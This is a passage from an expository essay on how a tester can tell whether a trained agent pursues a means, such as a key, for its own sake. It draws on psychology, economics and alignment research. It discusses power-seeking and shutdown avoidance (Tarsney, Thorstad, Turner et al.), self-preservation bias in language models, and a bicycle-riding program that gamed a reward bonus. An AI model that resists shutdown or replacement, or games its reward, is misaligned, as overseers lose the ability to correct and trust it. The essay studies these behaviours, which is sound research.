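The tester could instead start the agent beyond the choice point, on the far side of the doorway and without the key. The tester then doesn't have to steer the agent there, but the agent learns only about the last part of the route. If the program revises its estimate for each step towards its estimate for the next, the improved estimates still have to spread back to the square where the routes divide, so some runs should begin at the usual start.

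The tester could also supply records of another agent taking the direct route, since many programs can learn from runs they didn't make themselves. Moutoussis and colleagues give a human example. A patient they call Susie avoided coffee shops because she believed that everyone who went in was very well dressed and that people would mock her looks. She stood out of sight outside one for an hour and saw that most people were dressed casually. By her own account, this gave her the courage to start going in.

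The number of forced trips needed depends on the learning rate. An agent that always takes the route with the higher estimate needs 5 at a learning rate of 0.5, 31 at 0.1 and 321 at 0.01. An agent that sometimes takes the route with the lower estimate needs fewer, because it can make the remaining trips by its own choice. Suppose it takes the direct route with probability σ(direct estimate − key estimate). After 26 forced trips at a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for the direct route is about 85.5, and it takes that route on about 8% of runs. Moutoussis and colleagues found the same in their model, where response prevention only had to reduce the bad values enough to "unstick" the animal's choices, and further experience then reduced them the rest of the way.

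For a frozen language model, the tester can put a record of the trips and the points each one earned into the model's context, then run the test in the same conversation.

### What happens after the old response is blocked

Experiments on response prevention are a reason to interpret the retest cautiously. In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, people learned to avoid an unpleasant outcome by pressing a button. The experimenters then made the button unavailable, by removing it in one experiment and by instruction in the other. People's danger ratings and sweating rose sharply, then gradually fell as nothing bad happened. But when the button became available again, people went back to pressing it.

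These people may have kept pressing the button because it took so little effort that even a small doubt could justify it, as the word "low-cost" in the title suggests. The same was true of the foot pedal that students pressed to guard against a shock. A few safe trials rarely remove all doubt, so a tester who relied on the retest alone might conclude instead that these people had come to like pressing the button. The key detour wastes 4 points, so the tester should continue the forced trips until the agent's credence that the door is locked is well below 4%.

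An agent trained for longer may learn less from trying the alternative. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* compares rats that had learned over 8 or 20 days to avoid a shock by moving to a platform. For four days, the researchers blocked the platform with a clear barrier and played the warning tone without any shock. The two groups froze equally at first, but the rats with 20 days of training were still freezing more on the last day, and they avoided more persistently. They also pressed less for food even before the tone started. The researchers suggest that losing access to the platform put these rats into a general state of fear. If so, the barrier gave them a chance to learn that the tone was now harmless, but also frightened them while they were learning.

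A history of avoiding a danger doesn't by itself seem to stop animals from learning that the danger has passed. In three experiments, *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* compares rats that had learned to avoid shocks with "yoked" rats, whose shocks had depended on a partner's actions. Both groups lost their fear of the warning at a similar rate over two to four days without shocks, whether or not the safe platform was there. The two studies are compatible, since one varied the length of avoidance training and the other varied whether the rats could avoid shocks at all. A tester should still allow more forced trips for a heavily trained agent than its learning rate alone would suggest.

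People can also try the alternative and draw the wrong lesson from it. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that some anxious people treat a safe outcome as a narrow escape. Susie, for example, might visit a coffee shop, not be mocked, and conclude that she had nearly come to harm. They offer this hypothesis because their model predicts that avoidance should slowly fade, but in patients it often doesn't. So after the forced trips, the tester should check what the agent now expects from the direct route, using the bets described earlier or the agent's stored estimate where that can be read.

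### Informing the agent or training it

A serious objection to forced trips is that thirty-one rewarded walks through the doorway not only inform the agent about the direct route but also train it to take that route. If it then leaves the key behind, it may have learned that 92 is more than 88, or just picked up a new routine. The training could even weaken a terminal value that the agent had before the test, as could switching a network's learning back on.

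A control group can separate the effects of information and practice. The tester gives copies of the agent the same number of forced trips, but lengthens the path beyond the doorway so that the direct route takes 16 steps and pays only 84. These copies get as much practice but learn that the key route is still better. If they go back to fetching the key while the others stop, the agents are responding to the payoffs. If both groups stop, practice alone can explain it, and the tester has learned nothing about why the agent fetched the key before.

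Another answer is to tell the agent about the alternative without making it practise, as Susie did from outside the coffee shop. We might give a map to an agent that can read, or give a language model a record of someone else's runs, without changing its weights. This works only if the agent can use the information when choosing what to do.

The objection also weakens the evidence much more when the agent stops fetching the key than when it continues. Any training effect of the forced trips pushes the agent towards the direct route, so an agent that stops may be responding to the training rather than the information. If it still fetches the key despite both, its persistence is better evidence than before that it wants the key for its own sake.

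Each explanation predicts something about the retest, assuming that the agent has made enough paid trips by the direct route and that the key is available again:

| Why the agent was fetching the key | What it should do in the retest |
|---|---|
| It had never tried the direct route | Take the direct route |
| It falsely believed the door was still locked | Take the direct route, since the trips correct the belief as well |
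| Its stored estimates change slowly | Fetch the key at first, then switch after more trips |
| It values the key at more than 4 points for its own sake | Keep fetching the key |
| It is keeping the key in reserve | Keep fetching the key |

The retest doesn't distinguish an untried alternative from a false belief, but this hardly matters for the tester's purpose, because in both cases the agent wanted the key only as a means. The test still won't detect an agent that values the key for its own sake at less than 4 points, unless the tester shortens the detour.

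In the running illustration, after the tester had ruled out false belief and slow fading, an agent with an instrumental value still had a 32% chance of persisting. If the agent keeps fetching the key after the forced trips, the tester can also rule out the 0.2 chance that it had never tried the direct route, which lowers the 32% to 15%. The likelihood ratio rises from 3.0 to 6.3, and the probability that the agent values the key terminally rises from 0.43 to 0.61. The remaining 15% is the chance that an agent with an instrumental value knows the direct route is open and collects the key in case it needs it later.

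## Checking whether the agent is keeping a means in reserve

A driver carries a spare tyre on thousands of trips that don't need one, and pays for the fuel to move it, without valuing the tyre for its own sake. The spare has *option value*, the value of keeping a means available because it may be useful later. An agent can fetch the key for the same reason. It may be certain that the door is gone today and that the direct route is open, and still want the key in case a door comes back.

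### What a spare key is worth

For the key to have option value, the agent must be able to carry it from one run to the next. Suppose it can. The door is gone, but on each later run there is a 1% chance that it returns. If it returns and the agent has no key, the agent loses 100 points and the series of runs ends, so this can happen only once. Fetching the key wastes 4 points, as before. With *n* runs still to come after the present one, the chance that the door returns at some point is 1 − 0.99^*n*, so the key is worth:

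100 × (1 − 0.99^*n*)

| Runs still to come | What the key is worth | Worth a 4-point detour? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | Yes |
| 5 | 4.9 | Yes |
| 4 | 3.9 | No |
| 3 | 3.0 | No |
| 0 | 0 | No |

If the agent is going to fetch the key anyway, it should not wait, because waiting one run exposes it to an average loss of 1 point and saves it only 0.04. So it should fetch the key at once if five or more runs remain, and otherwise not fetch it at all.

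An agent that values getting the key at 6 points for its own sake fetches it whether there are ten runs to come or none. A tester can therefore start copies of the agent, without a key, at different points in the series and check whether those with five or more runs to come fetch the key and those with four or fewer don't. If the switch comes later in the series, the agent may want the key both in reserve and for its own sake. For example, an agent that wants a key in reserve and also values getting it at 2 points for its own sake would fetch it with three runs to come but not with two.

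The switch appears only if the agent knows when the series will end. If the series had a 1% chance of ending after every run, the key would be worth about 50 points on the first run and still about 50 on the thousandth, because the expected number of remaining runs would stay the same. The agent would do better to leave the key only if the chance of ending were above about 19%. At 1%, it would never lose interest in the key, however long a tester waited.

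But a reserve is useful only up to a point. An agent that already holds a key gains nothing from another unless keys break or get lost. If it goes on to collect a third and a fourth, the possibility that one door will return is a poor explanation.

### Why a firm keeps running at a loss

Economists see the same pattern in businesses that stay open while losing money. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) analyses a firm whose product's price moves randomly. The firm pays to open and pays again to close, and it can't recover either payment.

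Suppose a firm pays 10 to make each unit and, per unit of yearly output, 20 to open and 10 to close. The interest rate is 5%. Under simple accounting, the firm should open once the price passes 11, which covers the running cost plus a year's interest on the 20. It should close once the price falls below 9.50, when the yearly loss exceeds the interest on the 10. Dixit shows that the firm should open only at some price above 11 and close only at some price below 9.50, because the price may reverse after the firm acts, and a firm that has closed would have to pay to open again.

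When the price is between these two triggers, a running firm stays open and an idle firm stays idle, even though both face the same price and costs. Economists call this dependence on the past *hysteresis*. Dixit's numerical solutions show that it is significant even when the unrecoverable costs are small.

A cruder example shows why holding on can pay. A mine loses 2 a month, and reopening it after a closure would cost 30. Each month there is a 10% chance that the price recovers for good. The owner who stays open can expect to lose about 20 before the recovery, which is less than 30, so staying open is right. With a 5% chance the expected loss is 40, and the owner should close. (This ignores interest, and assumes that closing is free.)

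In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) notes that firms stay in business through long periods of operating losses, and offers option value as an explanation. The losses alone don't establish this, since the owner of a failing bakery may be too optimistic about next year or may love running a bakery. If closing and reopening cost nothing, a firm that stayed open only to preserve its option to operate should close as soon as it loses money, but a baker who loves the work would carry on.

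### Saving cigarettes for later

Experiments that make a reward unwanted often leave people free to keep it until they want it again. Hogarth and Chase (2011) had smokers press one key for points towards tobacco and another for points towards chocolate. The smokers then smoked as much as they wanted and chose between the keys again, without seeing what they won. They chose tobacco less often than before, but still more than 40% of the time. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' explanation is that the smokers knew they would want cigarettes again and were collecting them to smoke later.

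That is a plausible interpretation of the result, but the experiment didn't measure it. Saving also can't fully explain the result, because the smokers chose tobacco less often after a cigarette, and someone who was only stocking up for tomorrow would have no reason to do that.

In a later version of the procedure, participants had an obvious opportunity to save. In *Negative mood reverses devaluation of goal-directed drug-seeking favouring an incentive learning account* (Hogarth, He and colleagues, 2015), 44 smokers sat in front of a sealed pack of ten cigarettes of their favourite brand and believed they would receive the cigarettes they won, though they actually got cash. After they had smoked, the experimenters put half of them in a bad mood and half in a good one. The bad mood cancelled the usual drop in tobacco choice, and those whose mood worsened significantly chose tobacco more than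 they had before smoking. Hogarth and colleagues conclude that low mood raises the value people expect from a cigarette. On that account, these smokers were pursuing tobacco for what it would do for them, even though they had just smoked as much as they wanted.

How an experimenter devalues a reward therefore matters. Someone too full for crisps tonight may enjoy them tomorrow, but a spoiled food will still be bad. In the original snack experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, people took their winnings home. According to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, an older study had found that people under stress were more likely to keep working for a food they had eaten their fill of. When Buabang and colleagues made the food taste bad instead, both stressed and unstressed people rejected it. The results could differ because people in the older study were saving food for later, or simply because a bad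 taste puts people off more than a full stomach does.

Saving doesn't explain every such effect, though. In the lemonade experiments described earlier, people were drawn to the spoiled drink again when they could take the bottles away, even though nobody has a reason to save a disgusting lemonade. Eder and Dignath (2016), in *Cue-elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation*, had predicted this result because the bad taste was further off and people could avoid it altogether by never opening the bottle.

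In the money experiment, once gold bars reduced a student's pay, stockpiling them could only do harm. So the 36 students who adjusted less can't have been saving gold for later, unless they had misunderstood the announcement.

### Money, resources and staying in operation

A tester can make a key useless by permanently destroying the one lock it fits. This is harder to do with money because it has many uses. If one thing it could buy disappears, its owner can buy another, and an owner who wants nothing today may want something next year. An agent that wants money purely as a means will therefore gather it with no present use in mind, much as an agent that wants money for its own sake would. Allport's miser, who kept hoarding when times were good, may have been preparing for bad times.

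Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises this reasoning for three such means. He describes an agent's position by the set of *lotteries* it can choose from, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. Continuing to exist gives an agent more lotteries to choose from, assuming that by doing nothing it could always bring about whatever would have happened without it. Free information never shrinks the set, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power also enlarge the set, although Tarsney admits that this claim requires more idealisation, since no resource helps with every end.

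Philosophers disagree about how far agents would go to get such things. Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the second claim does not follow from the first. He says he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that the usefulness of power does not show that AI systems would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

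Part of the dispute concerns a theorem by Turner and colleagues (2021) about keeping options open. It covers all the ways a given set of rewards can be shuffled among the states an agent can reach. Under certain conditions, at least as many shuffles favour the move that leaves more options as favour the move that leaves fewer. Being shut down leaves only one state, so most shuffles favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies with an imaginary "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there, though a sensible agent would presumably see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another. Thorstad argues that counting states is therefore not much help in predicting how the agent would treat shutdown either. He also doubts that shuffled rewards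 are a good guide to the rewards a well-trained agent would come to have.

Tarsney thinks it is partly true that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options without some knowledge of what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other three should take the first option, which guarantees it one of those three. An agent that wants only one of the four should take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power predicts more about agents with a real prospect of nearly absolute power.

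A tester can rely on a much weaker claim than the one these philosophers dispute. Thorstad agrees that money is useful for many goals and that most people sometimes pursue it. That is enough to make gathering a modest amount, with little sacrifice, weak evidence of a terminal value. His bank robbery example does suggest that gathering money at the sacrifice of everything else is less ordinary and needs more explanation. But the agent might have a single final goal that outweighs all its others, and still want the money only as a means to it.

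It is harder to test whether an agent values continued operation for its own sake, because the agent must keep operating to do almost anything, including whatever the tester asks of it next. So an agent that resists being switched off halfway through a task has given no sign that it values its existence in itself.

### Removing the future use

To find out whether an agent is keeping a means in reserve, the tester has to change what the means could be used for later and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. The tester can do this in at least four ways.

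The tester can announce that the current run is the last, since a spare key is useless if no more runs follow. But the agent has to believe the announcement. If it suspects that ten more runs will follow, it should still fetch the key when it puts the chance of this above about 42%. If it suspects that a thousand will follow, a chance of just over 4% is enough, because the door would almost certainly return at some point. To make the announcement believable, the tester could train the agent with a visible counter that has always been right. If the means is money, even a true last period may not work, since people who know they are dying may save for their children.

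**Letting the means expire.** The tester could have the key crumble at the end of the present run, after three runs, or after ten. An agent that wants the key in reserve should make the detour for one that lasts ten more runs and leave one that lasts three. An expiring key is often easier to arrange than a believable last period.

**The tester can guarantee the end without the means.** If a spare key will hang beside any door that returns, the agent doesn't need to carry its own. This approach is the most useful one for general means, because the tester doesn't have to list their uses. Someone who saves only for security should be willing to swap the savings for an equally reliable promise to pay for whatever they turn out to need. An AI system that wants to keep running only so that a job gets done should accept replacement by one that will do the job better. *Quantifying Self-Preservation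 Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's advice about such a replacement when the model plays the old system and when it plays the new one.

The tester can vary the chance that the key will be useful again. With ten runs to come, the key is worth 4.9 points if the door has a 0.5% chance of returning on each run, and 3.9 points if the chance is 0.4%. An agent keeping the key in reserve should take it at 0.5% and leave it at 0.4%. If the tester says that the door will never return, the agent should leave the key however many runs remain.

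These tests don't all tell the same agents apart, because an agent can want a key for its own sake in more than one way. The agent that values getting the key ignores the number of runs left. But another agent might value *having* a key, at 1 point for each later run in which it holds one. It would make the detour with ten runs left but not with three, just like an agent preparing for the door.

| Situation | Wants a key in reserve | Values getting a key at 6 points | Enjoys having a key, at 1 point per later run |
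|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs to come, door may return | Fetches it | Fetches it | Fetches it |
| Three runs to come | Leaves it | Fetches it | Leaves it |
| Ten runs to come, key crumbles after this one | Leaves it | Fetches it | Leaves it |
| Ten runs to come, spare key beside any door | Leaves it | Fetches it | Fetches it |
| Ten runs to come, door can't return | Leaves it | Fetches it | Fetches it |

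A tester who used only the last run or the crumbling key would misclassify the agent in the last column. Guaranteeing the end and varying the chance of future use are better tests, because they change neither the key nor the time the agent has to enjoy it.

Tests of continued operation need the same care. After the agent finishes a task, the tester can let it choose between stopping now for a small reward and staying on with nothing to do. An agent that wanted to operate only to complete its tasks should take the reward if it believes no other task is coming.

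In the running illustration, keeping the key in reserve accounted for the remaining 15% chance that an agent with an instrumental value persists. Ruling out this explanation completely would reduce the chance to zero, and a single trip to the key would then prove that the value was terminal, but no real set of checks can do that. If failed checks and overlooked ends leave a 5% chance, the likelihood ratio is 19 and the probability of a terminal value is 0.83.

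### Caution that the agent doesn't recompute

Some of that remaining 5% will be agents that learned to be cautious and never check whether caution is still useful. A person who grew up with too little food may keep a full pantry for life, even filling it the week before moving abroad. Such a person would fail every test above without necessarily valuing the food for its own sake or having a particular shortage in mind.

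Training can easily produce this in the key agent. Suppose it trains on series of 100 runs and starts each series without a key. The best policy is to fetch a key on the first run and carry it to the end. The rule "get a key whenever you have none" produces the same behaviour, so it earns the same score. The agent never has to decide whether to fetch a key with three runs left, because by then it always has one. Nothing in its training would teach it to fetch a key with five runs left but not with four, and if a tester took its key away near the end, it would get another.

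Experience of late choices could correct the rule, but slowly. With three runs to come, fetching the key uses up 4 points and saves about 3 on average, so the agent loses only about 1 point each time it follows the rule. Whether the door returns is a matter of luck, and this variation hides so small a loss that it would take over a thousand such choices to show clearly. The agent can learn much faster from last runs, where fetching the key always loses the full 4 points. A tester should therefore let the agent meet many last runs without a key before drawing conclusions from what it does on one. These runs train the agent as well as inform it, so, as with the forced trips through the doorway, the result means more if the agent keeps fetching the key than if it stops.

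The tester can also check whether the agent can take into account how many runs are left. Suppose that some runs may turn dark, and that the agent can buy a lamp and keep it for later runs. If it buys lamps early in a series but stops near the end, it can evidently use the counter. If such an agent still fetches a key on the last run, a general habit of caution doesn't explain the trip, though a separate rule about keys might. But an agent that buys a lamp even on the last run probably ignores the counter altogether, so fetching a key then is hardly evidence that it wants the key for its own sake.

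## Conditions that make persistence evidence of a terminal value

The argument from persistence assumes that an agent that valued the means only instrumentally would stop pursuing it once it no longer served the end. This is true of a *robustly capable* agent, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines as one that acts in the best possible way after any change in its surroundings. For example, suppose an AI has learned to answer questions from weather reports, and then something interferes with the wind measurement, so the report wrongly says "no wind". A robustly capable AI would stop repeating the report's answer and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

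Few trained agents are that capable, but a tester only needs to show that the agent has adapted to one change, the withdrawal, and still pursues the means.

### The strengthened criterion

Persistence after a withdrawal is good evidence of a terminal value if all of these conditions hold:

1. The agent believes that the means is useless. An agent with a 5% doubt about the door has good reason to make a 4-point detour. If it can have either 4 points for certain or 100 points if the door is locked, it should take the 4 points.
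2. The agent has had enough experience to update. A stored value can take hundreds of unpaid trips to fade. The most that the agent will pay for the key should level off above zero and stay there.
3. The agent has tried the alternative. Otherwise, an agent that relies on stored values can't have learned that the direct route now pays 92. Its record since the withdrawal should show enough trips without the key to correct its estimate.
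4. The means has no future use. A spare key can be worth fetching if a locked door might return. The agent should still fetch the key when no door can return, or when a spare will hang beside any door that does.
5. The means serves no second end. The key's corner might also be a refuge from a hazard, for example. The agent should still fetch the key when it has an easier way to reach any other end that a critic can name.
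6. Pursuit has a real cost. If the detour loses nothing, even an agent with no interest in the key has no reason to avoid it. The agent should give up points that it would otherwise try to keep.
7. The agent finds a new route to the means when the tester blocks the old one. A habit ties an action to a familiar situation, so it doesn't tell the agent what to do in an unfamiliar one. The agent should reach the key by a path it has never used.

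The belief condition requires the agent to know what has changed, not just that something has. Bellot and colleagues prove that if an AI learns only that some part of its surroundings has changed, but not how, an observer can't rule out any choice it might make, however much of its earlier behaviour they have seen. The proof assumes that the AI understood its original surroundings accurately and chooses whatever it expects to be best. If such an AI heard only that "the doors are different now", it might fetch the key because it expected a second lock.

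Mistaken beliefs can explain much odd behaviour. Arghal and colleagues decoded a language model's map of a grid from its internal activity, then compared the model's moves with both the real grid and the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were the best available moves on the decoded map. The decoded maps were rough, especially about walls, so the figure is only an estimate of how often the model acted sensibly on a wrong belief.

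The loss from pursuing the means has to be large enough for the agent to respond to it. Bellot and colleagues also consider agents that reliably reject an option only if it is worse than another by more than some margin. If the key agent treats any difference under 5 points as a tie, it may take the 88-point route without wanting the key. The tester can measure this margin by offering the agent two routes to the goal without keys and varying the difference in their lengths.

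The agent's training also affects how surprising a wasteful detour is. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that meet many more game levels that distinguish a proxy goal from the true goal after training than during it. Only grids without a locked door distinguish wanting the key from wanting the goal. If 1% of training grids had no door, always fetching the key lost the agent an average of only 0.04 points per run. Training would therefore have done little to discourage fetching the key, whatever the agent's reason for doing it.

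### Why a new route counts against habit

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) defines a habit as behaviour that continues after the outcome has lost its value or the response has stopped producing it. By that definition, an agent that wants the key for its own sake can look exactly like one that fetches the key out of habit. The tester can also tell them apart by blocking the route.

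In Keramati and colleagues' model, an animal can act on stored values, which is fast, or plan, which is slower but more accurate. When it plans, it gives up the rewards it could have earned in that time. If it earns 2 points a second on average and planning takes 3 seconds, it gives up 6 points, so it should plan only if better information is likely to improve its choice by more than that. After long training, its stored values are precise and one option is clearly best, so planning is rarely worthwhile. This fits an old observation that rats in T-shaped mazes at first pause at the junction and look both ways, but do so much less after extensive training.

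A blocked path may put the key agent in a situation where its stored values are uncertain, which makes planning worthwhile again. If the agent then works out a new way to reach the key, it is not just repeating an old sequence of moves. If its planning also takes account of the missing door, it has made an informed choice to pursue the key.

But an agent can sometimes get round an obstacle without planning. If it stores a value for every square and always steps to the best neighbouring one, it can walk round a single block. To prevent this, the tester can build a wall that makes the agent first move away from the key, through squares with low stored values. The tester should lengthen the direct route by the same number of steps, so that the detour still wastes 4 points. If only the path to the key became 4 steps longer, the detour would waste 8 points, and an agent that valued the key at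 6 points would give up.

Habit can also select a goal, which the agent then plans how to reach. Someone who has changed jobs may set off for the old office by mistake and skilfully avoid a closed road on the way. The key agent could similarly settle on "get the key" out of habit and then plan how to get it. So a new route rules out a fixed sequence of movements, but not a habitual choice of subgoal. To check for that, the tester can remind the agent that the door is gone just before it chooses, and then see whether it still goes for the key.

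If the agent doesn't find a new route to the key, it may just be bad at finding routes. The tester can check this by blocking its usual path to the goal. If the agent finds another way to the goal but not to the key, that suggests it was fetching the key out of habit.

### Identifying a reward by changing the environment

Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied a more general version of the tester's problem, which is how much an agent's behaviour can reveal about what it wants. The most encouraging result comes from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), which describes an agent in a maze that takes the shortest path to a square called x from wherever it starts. Some of these paths pass through another square, y. This behaviour fits both an agent that wants only x and one that also wants y, but less.

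The tester then rebuilds the walls. In one new maze, the agent's path shows that y is rewarding in its own right. In another, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away. The tester now knows that the agent wants both squares and has some information about how much it wants each.

Amin and Singh's general method starts by pairing states. In each state, the agent can stay or switch to the other. If it chooses to stay in A when it could switch to B, it must want A at least as much as B. Neither state leads anywhere else, so the agent can't want either as a means to some third thing. For the key agent, this would be like choosing between standing still forever with the key and standing still forever without it.

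By repeating these comparisons, the tester finds the states that the agent wants most and least. The tester then lets the agent choose between staying in another state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 30%, the other state has a reward of 0.3 on a scale from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). The tester can search for this point of indifference for all the states at once, and each experiment halves the uncertainty about every state's reward. With 64 states, it takes 6 experiments to find the best state, 6 to find the worst, and 7 more to measure the rewards of all the others to within 1% of the scale.

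This works only under strong assumptions:

- The agent acts optimally in every environment, including ones it has never met.
- The tester can make any action in any state lead anywhere.
- The tester can see what the agent would do in every state.
- Rewards attach to a fixed list of states, and at least two states have different rewards.

Even then, the tester learns the rewards only up to a choice of units and a constant added to every state's reward. Some rewards must differ because an agent that wants nothing can behave in any way, including exactly like an agent that wants a key.

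A tester who can only move walls has less power. Amin and Singh simulated this with 100-square grids in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When they observed the agent in only one maze, even the best of their many attempts misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points. They then let the tester choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining possible reward functions as it could. They prove that this strategy rules out nearly as many as the best possible strategy while using only slightly more mazes.

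Arghal and colleagues doubt that the assumptions hold for agents built on language models. The strengthened criterion replaces some of these assumptions with checks. The tester checks that the agent knows the door is missing, has had time to adjust and has tried the direct route, rather than assuming that it will respond optimally. The tester also looks for second ends rather than assuming a complete list of what the agent might want. Passing these checks supports a conclusion about one means in a few environments. This is a much more limited result than Amin and Singh's theorem, but it relies on weaker assumptions.

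### Rewards that don't change behaviour

Trainers often reward means as well as ends because, as Marklund and colleagues note, this can speed up learning. An agent trained this way need not come to want the means for its own sake. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a kind of added reward that never changes which behaviour is best.

To use it, the trainer gives every state *s* a number, Φ(*s*), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, the trainer adds this to its reward:

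γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The key example has no discounting, so γ is 1. Suppose the potential is 10 while the agent holds the key, and 0 otherwise, including after the run ends. The agent gains 10 points when it picks up the key and loses 10 when it finishes the run with it. The total for the key route is therefore the same as if there had been no bonus:

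| Bonus for the key | Key route, door removed | Direct route, door removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 92 |
| 10 points, taken back at the end | 88 | 92 |
| 10 points, kept | 98 | 92 |

An agent that maximises its total reward leaves the key behind in the first two cases and fetches it in the third. So rewarding an agent for picking up a key may leave its best behaviour unchanged.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example of how other bonuses can fail. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm were training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles around its starting point, collecting the bonus during the half of each lap when it was heading towards the goal. A bonus based on potentials would have cancelled those gains during the other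 half.

Ng and colleagues' guarantee is about the best behaviour, so it covers an agent that finds that behaviour, but not necessarily one that is still learning. Without discounting, it also requires that every run eventually ends and that the final state has a potential of 0. Conversely, they prove that any other added reward can change the best behaviour in some environment, unless we know more about the environment. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the original proof needs a condition on how states lead to one another, and later work has weakened that condition.

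This doesn't contradict Amin and Singh, because they attach rewards to states alone. A potential-based bonus depends on both the state the agent leaves and the one it enters, so the trainer can add a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtract it when the agent leaves. A reward that depends only on the state entered can't work that way unless it is the same for every state.

Wiewiora (2011) proves a related result about agents that learn stored values. Suppose one agent receives potential-based bonuses, and another receives none but starts with stored values that are higher by the same potentials. Given the same experiences, both agents make the same updates throughout learning, and under many common rules for choosing actions they also behave the same way. So we can't always tell from behaviour whether a trainer rewarded an agent for getting the key or the agent started with a high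 stored value for having it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which other changes to a reward leave behaviour the same. One is a change in the reward for something that can't happen. While the door is locked, the agent can't walk through the doorway without the key, so its behaviour fits any reward for walking through without it, including a penalty of 50 points. Once the tester removes the door, an agent with that penalty would still fetch the key. Avoiding the penalty is a second end that few testers would think of. The tester can check for it by opening another path to the goal that doesn't go through the doorway.

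Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a reward can depend on where an action leads, even unlimited data on optimal behaviour in one environment may place no constraint on the rewards for actions whose results differ in a new environment. They suggest collecting data from several environments, as Amin and Singh do. They also assume that the agent chooses in the way the observer supposes.

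### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the observer doesn't know how the agent chooses. They divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, with all its skills and biases. The continued trips to the key then have at least three explanations:

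- The agent wants the key and is good at getting what it wants.
- The agent wants only the goal and is bad at adjusting to missing doors.
- The agent hates the key and always does the opposite of what would serve it best.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce the behaviour from the reward. Their proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help identify its reward function, because an observer who knows nothing about the planner can always suppose one that produces the observed behaviour in each of them.

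Preferring simple explanations does not reliably rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, the explanation that an agent wants nothing and just follows fixed instructions is close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation, so that the agent hates the key and always chooses badly, makes the program barely any longer. They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than the simplest ones.

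They assume that the observer knows the agent's behaviour and environment perfectly but knows nothing about how rational the agent is. The results about simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* that can't come from observation alone, either about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or about which rewards are likely.

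This matters for the strengthened criterion because most of its checks rely on further evidence from behaviour. Even the bet about the door reveals the agent's belief only if the agent wants points and understands bets. A critic could explain every result on the list by proposing an odd enough planner.

But someone who tests a trained agent usually knows more than its behaviour. They may have the code, the reward, the training record and the network's internal activity. If the training program made actions more likely whenever they earned points, it is hard to believe that the agent hates points and always chooses badly. This knowledge doesn't settle whether the key has become a terminal value, but it narrows down the planners worth considering.

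### Calibrating the test with reference agents

Another way to use knowledge of training is to run the test on *reference agents*, which a tester trains so as to know in advance whether they value the means for its own sake. Suppose the tester trains 50 networks with a 10-point bonus for the key, which they keep, and another 50 with no reward except for reaching the goal. Both groups have the same design, grids and amount of training as the agent under test. All 100 networks learn to fetch the key while the door is locked.

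The tester then runs all 100 networks through the whole test, including the checks. Suppose that 47 of the networks trained with a bonus persist, and 9 of those trained only on the goal do. The likelihood ratio is 0.94/0.18, or about 5.2. This measured ratio is rough because the second group has only 50 networks. Its true rate of persistence could easily be anywhere from 10% to 31%, which would put the ratio between about 3 and 10.

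The tester has to choose the bonus carefully. If it follows Ng and colleagues' formula, the trained networks may treat the key just as they would without the bonus. If the bonus is only 2 points, they should skip a detour that loses them 4 points. If it is 10 points, nearly all of them will probably persist, but this is weak evidence of how often an agent that values the key at 5 points would persist. The tester should therefore use several sizes of bonus.

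A more serious difficulty is that some of these networks may have come to want the key for its own sake, even though they were rewarded only for the goal. This is what the test is supposed to detect. If it were true of 4 of the 9 that persisted, the rate for the others would be 5 out of 46 and the ratio would be about 8.6, so the test would be better than it looked.

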